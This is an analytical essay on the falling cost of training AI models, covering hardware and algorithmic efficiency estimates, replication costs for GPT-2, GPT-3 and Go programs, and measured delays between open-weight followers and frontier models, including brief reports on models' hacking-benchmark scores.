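The final column gives the cost of every run as if it had used H100s at 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour. This removes the effect of better chips, so the column is better for comparing the amount of computation. The column before it is closer to what an outsider would have had to pay at the time. Grok 4 took about 1,500 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run, but renting the chips at the time of each run would have cost only about 180 times as much.

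Google would have paid far less than any of these prices for AlphaGo Zero. Cottier and colleagues value a first-generation TPU at about $5,500, the geometric mean of a low estimate of its manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. Including its share of servers and networking raises this to $11,000. If the chips were two years old, the forty-day run used up only about $0.3 million of their value. The table omits that figure because a follower without its own chip designs could not have obtained the chips at that price.

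| Run | Year | FLOP | Rent on chips of the time | Rent on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2017 | 2.8 × 10²² | $0.38 million | $45,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 2017 | 3.3 × 10²³ | $4.5 million | $0.53 million |
| KataGo, 19 days | 2019 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | $25,000 | $2,600 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $7 million | $0.5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $80 million | $32 million |
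| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $800 million | $800 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining only | 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $16 million | $16 million |
| Hypothetical frontier run | 2026 | 10²⁷ | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

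## How fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls

Newer chips alone would cut the cost of renting hardware for GPT-3's training run from about $7 million to about $0.5 million. A developer who wants a model of GPT-3's level today would also need much less computation, because training methods and training text are better. Chips and methods both keep improving, so the cost of a replication depends heavily on when it is done.

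### Two rates in one formula

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the fall in cost into two parts. Hardware price-performance determines how much computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model that computation produces. If each improves by a constant factor every year, then:

cost after t years = starting cost / (a × h)^t

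Here a is the factor by which better methods reduce the computation each year, and h is the factor by which a dollar buys more of it. Epoch AI's rates are about 3 for pretraining algorithms and 1.37 for hardware, so the cost falls by a factor of about 4.1 a year. A result that costs $100 million today would cost $24 million after one year and $6 million after two. It would reach $1 million after:

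ln(100) / ln(3 × 1.37) ≈ 3.3 years

The hardware rate is the better known of the two. Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and corrects for inflation, so the formula gives costs in constant dollars. A newer Epoch AI estimate is that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Nvidia's GB300, for example, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast.

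Using 1.49 instead of 1.37 for a shortens the wait for a hundredfold reduction only from 3.3 years to 3.1. But the published values of a differ so much that the wait could be anything from one year to six.

### Estimating the algorithmic rate

Researchers often compare language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. To estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given loss falls, they fit an equation to the losses of many models and then calculate how much compute a later method would need to match an earlier one.

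Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on the same few collections of text. They started from a known relationship between loss and scale:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let parameters and tokens become more valuable over time, by replacing N and D with:

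N × e^(α′ × years) and D × e^(β′ × years)

The fit finds the values of α′ and β′ that best explain why newer models have lower losses than older models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so savings in parameters (N) and tokens (D) multiply. For example, if the parameters and tokens needed to reach a given loss each halved every 16 months, the compute needed would halve every eight months.

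Ho and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and is the source of the rounded figure of 3.

Anson Ho and his coauthors tested about 90 versions of the equation, and their preferred one predicted the losses of models left out of the fit well. But an equation that predicts losses well can still overstate how much better methods contributed. Models grew while methods improved, and developers with the largest budgets often had the best methods. The equation assumes that all developers' methods were equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate far too high. Ho, the study's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least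 understood driver of AI progress* that the objection may be devastating.

A simpler approach is to choose a level of performance and plot the least training compute that reached it at each date. This avoids the equation but leaves very few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair alone would imply that the compute required falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

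Ho's survey for Epoch AI also lists less extreme estimates from 2025, with central values between a factor of 3 and a factor of 20 a year. Most have very wide ranges, and all are mainly about pretraining, because developers publish little about how much computation they use for post-training. Ho guesses that the factor is 10 a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

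### A few changes whose value grows with scale

Researchers can train models with old and new methods themselves instead of comparing published models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with a small transformer and reversed one modern improvement at a time. Most of these improvements reduced the computation needed for the same performance by less than a factor of two.

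The paper also compared modern transformers with LSTMs, which most language models used before 2017. Unlike a transformer, an LSTM can't look back at earlier tokens directly and keeps only a running summary of them. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed to reach a fairly high loss by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

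Replacing LSTMs with modern transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the factor of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho's study for 2012 to 2023. They think most of the difference comes from scale. At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, the reduction from the same replacement rose to a factor of 29.

This happens when loss falls faster with added computation for one network than for the other. Suppose that the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^−α for the old network and C^−β for the new one, where C is the training compute. The saving is then proportional to:

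C^(1 − α/β)

If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, for illustration, the saving is proportional to C^0.2, so multiplying the computation by 100,000 makes the saving ten times larger.

The other change that depends on scale is a corrected balance between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers with more compute use most of the increase to train larger models. DeepMind showed in 2022, with its Chinchilla model, that the amount of text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. Following the earlier recommendation wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones.

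Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the typical scale of notable models in 2023:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Their more exact total is a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The gain was much lower for smaller runs. The table includes an intermediate value from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) and gives the cost of renting H100s for each run, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour.

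| Training compute | Reduction, 2012–2023 | Per year | Rent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20-fold | 1.3 | $0.02 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155-fold | 1.6 | $1.60 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360-fold | 2.1 | $21,000 |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones. This follows from their curves, but the small budgets in question are very small. A $21,000 run is already in the bottom row of the table, and every language-model follower in the previous section spent far more. The finding matters more for students and hobbyists, who may also overlook a valuable idea because it does little at the scale they can afford to test.

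The extrapolation is also very long. All the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ho, citing the same research, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, while the revised paper gives 3,360-fold at about an eighth of that compute. Under the revised curves, the lower compute would explain only a small part of that gap. The exact total therefore deserves little confidence. But the two large changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves by 25 per cent in either direction.

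A follower's savings also depend on which methods the leader used. Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if everyone had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, an estimate like Ho's would still show years of algorithmic progress, because the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. But nobody would have invented anything after 2018, so a follower copying a 2020 transformer in 2025 would save no compute.

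Gundlach and colleagues also show that the yearly improvement of mixture-of-experts models, the type that DeepSeek uses, depends on which models they are compared with. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 per cent a year as they grow. They are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement in that comparison is zero.

The formula therefore needs a value of a that starts from the leader's own method. GPT-3 predates the Chinchilla correction, so developers replicating it could save compute by training a smaller model on more text. Developers replicating a 2025 model can't make that saving, so the compute required may fall more slowly than the historical average.

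### How much comes from better text

Ho has doubts about his own guess of a factor of 10 a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should have been about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different. One explanation is that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from the training data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

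*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to choose useful text. Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, since losses on different texts are not comparable.

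Better text reduced the computation 12-fold over the six years, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains would give a 44-fold reduction. When Patel and Han changed both at once, the computation fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or 15-fold over six years, although they describe the two gains as mostly independent. As in Gundlach's experiments, combining improvements measured one at a time overstates the total.

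The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $16 on H100s. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, because they can learn from almost any text and need more of it than strict filters leave. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly for keeping very large runs stable, which a test at this scale can't measure.

Training on another model's outputs can save even more compute. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from Google's BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This appears to be a thirtyfold improvement only because the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

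The next table shows how long the cost takes to fall a hundredfold under each estimate, with h at 1.37. The ranges are not strictly comparable, since Patel and Han's covers one standard deviation and the others cover 80 or 95 per cent.

| Estimate | a | Wait | Wait across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 6.0 years | 5.6–6.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | 4.4 years | Not given |
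| Ho and colleagues, with a later, wider interval | 3 | 3.3 years | 1.0–6.4 years |
| Ho's guess in 2026, including post-training | 10 | 1.8 years | 1.1–4.6 years |

### What actual retrainings have cost

Several developers have trained systems that match older ones, so the formula can be compared with what they paid. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, according to Pilz and colleagues, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. The cost of training an image-recognition program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

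The fall in cost is best documented for GPT-2. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, which comes to $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. Karpathy trained a model to the same level in 2024 for $672. In January 2026, his nanochat project reached it in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for $73.

Contributors kept improving nanochat by using lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches. Switching to a new dataset from Nvidia cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. In June 2026, the latest record listed on RepoPilot, a site that describes software projects, was 1.65 hours, set on 14 March. A run of that length costs about $40 at nanochat's price of $24 an hour for the whole machine.

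| Result | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 93 per cent | $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3's level | $4.6 million (2020) | $0.46 million, claimed (2022) | 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2's level | $43,000 (2019) | $672 (2024) | 2.3-fold |
| GPT-2's level | $43,000 (2019) | $40 (2026) | 2.7-fold |

All four annual rates of decline are below the factor of 4.1 that Epoch AI's rates imply. If the cost had fallen by a factor of 4.1 a year, reaching GPT-2's level would now cost about $2 instead of $40. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.37 a year, everything else accounts for a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 in the language-model rows.

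These are also the lowest reported prices. Meta's replication of GPT-3, from the same year as Mosaic's claim, cost more, at $1.98 million for its main run. GPT-2 is an unusually favourable case too, because many people have worked on reproducing it cheaply. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, calls this effort an odd obsession. The $40 figure excludes the cost of the experiments that led to it.

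Byrnes and Gundlach have each tried to explain where the savings on GPT-2 came from. Byrnes calls his figures for the $73 run a rough possibility, and Gundlach warns that his inputs for the $672 run could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

| Source of the saving | Gundlach, $672 run | Byrnes, $73 run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10 | 6 |
| Better text and use of it | 3 | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | Not separated | 5 |
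| Better utilisation and other engineering | 2.1–2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 64–74 | 600 |

Gundlach's hardware factor is larger even though his comparison ends earlier. He uses an H100 peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the chip's normal 16-bit peak. With the 16-bit figure, the hardware factor would be about 5.5, close to Byrnes's, and a factor of about four would have to come from engineering.

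Gundlach attributes the threefold reduction in FLOP partly to better text and partly to how the developers used it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection about ten times, while Karpathy did not repeat any text. Some of the reduction may also apply only to these tests, because the new text is educational and resembles the questions.

The formula has no separate term for utilisation, so it is easy to count twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent when it installs more chips, and whose engineers then bring it back to 60. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60 per cent utilisation would be counting the gain twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving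 about fourfold a year. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei may know of improvements that Anthropic hasn't published.

### When a jump looks like a rate

Some of the fastest progress on record comes from a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the training text stays the same. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

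The 31-fold gain over 22 months works out to a factor of 6.5 a year. But the first entry used a recipe close to that of 2019, so competitors could add improvements that had already been published in the years since. If the gain covers all the progress since 2019, as Gundlach assumes, the rate is only a factor of 1.6 a year.

METR's classification of the records supports the slower rate. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ones gave 3.0, and ideas that the competitors invented gave 1.6. The invented ideas amount to a factor of 1.3 a year. That is probably too low for the field as a whole, because other researchers were also inventing techniques during those months, and some of those are counted among the borrowed ones. At least one of the competition's own inventions, a method for adjusting a model's parameters called Muon, also worked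 at a much larger scale when Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2.

KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in compute relative to ELF OpenGo is even harder to convert into an annual rate. KataGo overtook ELF 13 months after Facebook released its prototype, which implies a factor of about 37 a year. The tenfold reduction relative to Leela Zero, whose method dates from October 2017, implies a factor of only about 4 a year. Both rates depend on a single program and on how inefficient its predecessor was, so neither describes steady progress.

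Such a number can be badly misleading. If we start from ELF's $1.3 million and set *a* to 37 and *h* to 1.37, the formula gives a cost of about $10 for a program of that level by May 2021. The cheapest confirmed run from scratch, KataGo's third, still cost at least $16,000.

Part of KataGo's reduction in compute fits a longer trend. KataGo needed about a quarter as many games as ELF, equivalent to halving the number every six and a half months. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study of programs that learn by trial and error in video games and simulated physical tasks, in which the experience needed for a given performance halved every 5 to 18 months. The rest of the reduction, from shorter searches and smaller networks, is better treated as a one-time gain that a follower gets by using KataGo's method instead of ELF's. After that, the follower can expect ordinary progress.

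### The price of using a model

The price of using language models has fallen faster than the cost of training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token at the time. From April 2024 to late 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year.

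The rate depended strongly on the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI gives a wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Part of the difference is that many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds to the cost of a whole test but not to the price per token.

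Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, that costs fall about 13-fold a year, also concerns the cost of reaching a benchmark score with an existing model. Replacing 4.1 with 13 in the formula for training costs would shorten the wait for a hundredfold reduction from 3.3 years to 1.8, but there is no evidence that training costs have fallen that quickly.

Prices also fall when companies cut their profit margins to compete, even if efficiency hasn't improved. *The Price of Progress* therefore looks separately at open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can offer, and divides out the falling price of hardware. It attributes the remaining decline, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms. This rate happens to match Ho's figure for pretraining, but it measures something else. Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects small models that learned from larger ones.

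Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. People who use these models are running copies of them rather than replicating the training.

Developers can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training. A smaller model needs less computation for each answer, but it has to learn from much more text to match a larger one. Patel and Han write that companies train some frontier models on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would make the best use of the training compute. A company with millions of users can recover the extra training cost through cheaper answers. A follower who only wants to reach the same performance could train a larger model on less text, and pay less for training than the leader did, even with the same methods and chips.

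## Why cheaper replication does not close the gap to a moving frontier

By 2026, matching GPT-2 cost about $40, a thousandth of what OpenAI's run would have cost in 2019. Nobody has caught up with OpenAI by doing this, because OpenAI has used the same improvements in chips and methods to build much stronger models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. They adapted both ideas from a 2020 paper by Tucker and others about methods that learn from less data.

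Suppose a large developer spends $100 million today to train a model with a new ability, and the cost of training that ability falls by a factor of 4.1 a year. A company with $10 million can afford it after 20 months, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after six and a half years. But by the time the smaller company can afford it, the large developer's $100 million buys training that would have cost $1 billion at the start. The large developer still has ten times the smaller company's budget, so it will probably be the first to reach the next ability too.

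Budgets stay constant in this example, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest spenders. Pilz and colleagues conclude that growing budgets have widened the leaders' advantage.

### Did Go have a ceiling?

The leader's advantage shrinks if there is a limit to how good a system can get, or to how good anyone needs it to be. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget can improve them by almost nothing. A voice control system that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands gains little from recognising rare words better. Once the leader reaches such a limit, the access effect continues and smaller developers catch up.

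Outsiders matched DeepMind's class of Go program within about two years, but Go programs had not yet reached the limit of their strength. KataGo's third run ended more than 700 Elo above its 19-day run, a gap at which the stronger program should win about 98 per cent of games.

The target in Go stayed fixed. DeepMind had stopped competing, so its published programs got no stronger, and the strength needed to beat every human hardly changed. Someone who wants a superhuman program to study with may not care about another 700 Elo, so for that person Go did have a practical ceiling.

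Pilz and colleagues note that in zero-sum competition, where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a small lead can be worth a great deal. DeepMind's forty-day run took about 200 times as much computation as KataGo's 19-day run. If DeepMind had stayed in Go and used that much computation again with KataGo's methods, it would very likely have been far ahead once more, since KataGo gained 700 Elo with only 13 times the computation of its 19-day run and some further improvements in method. The Go replications therefore show how little computation followers need to reach a fixed level, but they are little evidence of how followers would do against a leader that keeps adding computation.

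### How long a follower stays behind

The length of the delay follows from a short calculation. It uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better methods. Let the leader's effective compute be L × G^t after t years, so that it grows G-fold a year, and let the follower always have a fraction f of it. The follower reaches the leader's level of time t after a delay of d years, when:

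f × L × G^(t + d) = L × G^t

Dividing both sides by L × G^t leaves f × G^d = 1, and so:

d = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year and methods improve about threefold, so G is about 15. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then ten months behind. The rate for methods is uncertain, so the table also gives the delay in months for a lower and a higher estimate of that rate.

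| Follower's share of compute | Methods improve 2.1-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| One third | 5.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| One tenth | 11.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| One hundredth | 23.5 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

The time t drops out of the formula, so the follower stays the same number of months behind even though its cost of reaching any fixed level falls every year. Faster progress shortens this lag without changing the follower's share of the compute.

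The formula assumes that both developers have the same methods at the same time, that performance depends only on effective compute, and that the follower's budget grows in step with the leader's. The last of these is a lot to ask. With a constant number of dollars, the follower's effective compute grows only 4.1-fold a year, through cheaper hardware and better methods, and the delay increases by:

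1 − ln(4.1) / ln(15) ≈ 0.48 years per year

A follower that starts ten months behind would be almost 16 months behind a year later.

In that case, "behind" can also mean two things. At the start, the follower is at the level the leader was at ten months earlier, but it will need 20 months to reach the leader's current level. People can measure the ten-month figure, but the 20-month figure is a forecast.

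### Measured delays

A measurement needs a single score for models that have often taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The ECI also estimates how sharply each test separates weaker models from stronger ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, used the simpler version to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

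Other measurements focus on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for hacking skills. The latest general figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares the release date of each model's weights with that of the first public closed model to score at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index.

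| Follower | Measure | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, to October 2025 | ECI | 3 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
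| GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 5.8 | Raschka |

All the models named in the table have open weights. The average for Chinese models covers earlier years, when the strongest open-weight models came from Meta.

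Raschka's figures give the gap on the day of release, when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model came out in those 29 days. Epoch AI's averages are higher partly because they include such waits.

Measuring from release dates can also hide part of the leader's advantage. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Followers also test their models before release, but probably for less time.

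### Easy tests and private tests

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, but in DeepSeek's own results the model was about as capable as models released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests use unpublished questions. The scores below show why the choice of tests matters so much.

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
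|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Translating programs, not public | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

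GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score near the maximum on the mathematics tests, so those tests can't measure how much stronger one model is than the other. Across the whole set of tests, CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 13 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

Developers can also raise a model's scores on public tests by training it on similar tasks or by failing to remove the test questions from its training text. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found the best open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Faulty setups could explain part of the difference. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and a mistake in a company's setup can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented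 and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking or very long documents, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

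scaling01 put K3 only about six weeks behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index, which weights everyday agent and coding tasks heavily. The gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The difference was larger in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

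Open-weight models had this kind of ability soon afterwards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests support the main point. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Reaching this threshold still doesn't mean matching the leader's full strength, and Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

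It is much less clear whether the general gap is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and METR has tested few open models. On scaling01's ECI trends, by contrast, Anthropic gains 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so Anthropic covers the same eight-point gap in four months and Moonshot in seven.

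From those trends, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot may have done so about seven weeks early, if Raschka's index and scaling01's agree. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index on 4 November, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost as high as Mythos Preview. But on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues give an ECI score of 174, compared with scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview.

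### Why followers are closer than their compute suggests

The formula can be tested on models with published compute estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, with an ECI score of 148 against GPT-5's 150. That difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the second figure speculative. If OpenAI's training compute kept growing fivefold a year after GPT-5, Moonshot had about one twenty-fourth as much in January, so:

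d = ln(24) / ln(15) ≈ 1.2 years

The real delay was six months, less than half of that. K2.5 needed to use its compute about 11 times as efficiently as GPT-5, but if methods improve threefold a year, six months of progress gives a factor of only 1.7. That leaves a factor of nearly 7 unexplained. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the unexplained factor falls to about 4.

DeepSeek-R1 fits the same pattern. It took about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, but was still 130 days behind by Raschka's measure.

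Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might compensate. It could invent better methods, and a shortage of chips is a good reason to look for them. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders can also copy anything a follower publishes, which cancels the follower's advantage.

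Copying the leader's methods can be fairly quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would have to train its own, which might take three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Fable 5.1's level in 64 days, so Moonshot had probably done most of the work before Fable 5.1 came out.

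Training on the leading model's outputs probably helps most. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, the saving was several-fold on science questions and far larger on mathematics problems, so a narrow skill seems to take much less compute to copy than general ability. Smaller copies also performed worse. R1 scored 72 per cent on the science questions, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62 and one with 1.5 billion scored 34.

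If outputs cut the follower's compute needs by a factor s, the delay becomes:

d = ln(1 / (f × s)) / ln(G)

With a tenth of the compute and an s of 3, the formula gives a gap of 5.3 months, close to many of the measured gaps. The agreement is only suggestive, because s is a guess and training for the tests could produce the same result. The formula also fails when f × s is greater than 1, because it then puts the follower ahead of the leader, which is impossible by copying alone.

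Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leader finds something new and jumps ahead, and the others then work out how it was done. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the next period, when developers focused on agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The catch-up time therefore fell by 29 to 44 per cent, less than the halving per period that SemiAnalysis describes. These figures measure the time to match the first model of each period, and the leaders had released better ones by then.

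### What could lengthen the delay

Leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread mainly when employees change jobs, when details leak, or when another developer makes the same discovery. A leading developer can also withhold the model itself. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so followers could not freely collect its answers to train on.

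A follower can lag for reasons other than a lack of compute. Amazon built the largest known AI data centre, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier at release, much further than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and restrictions on chip sales to China could widen such differences.

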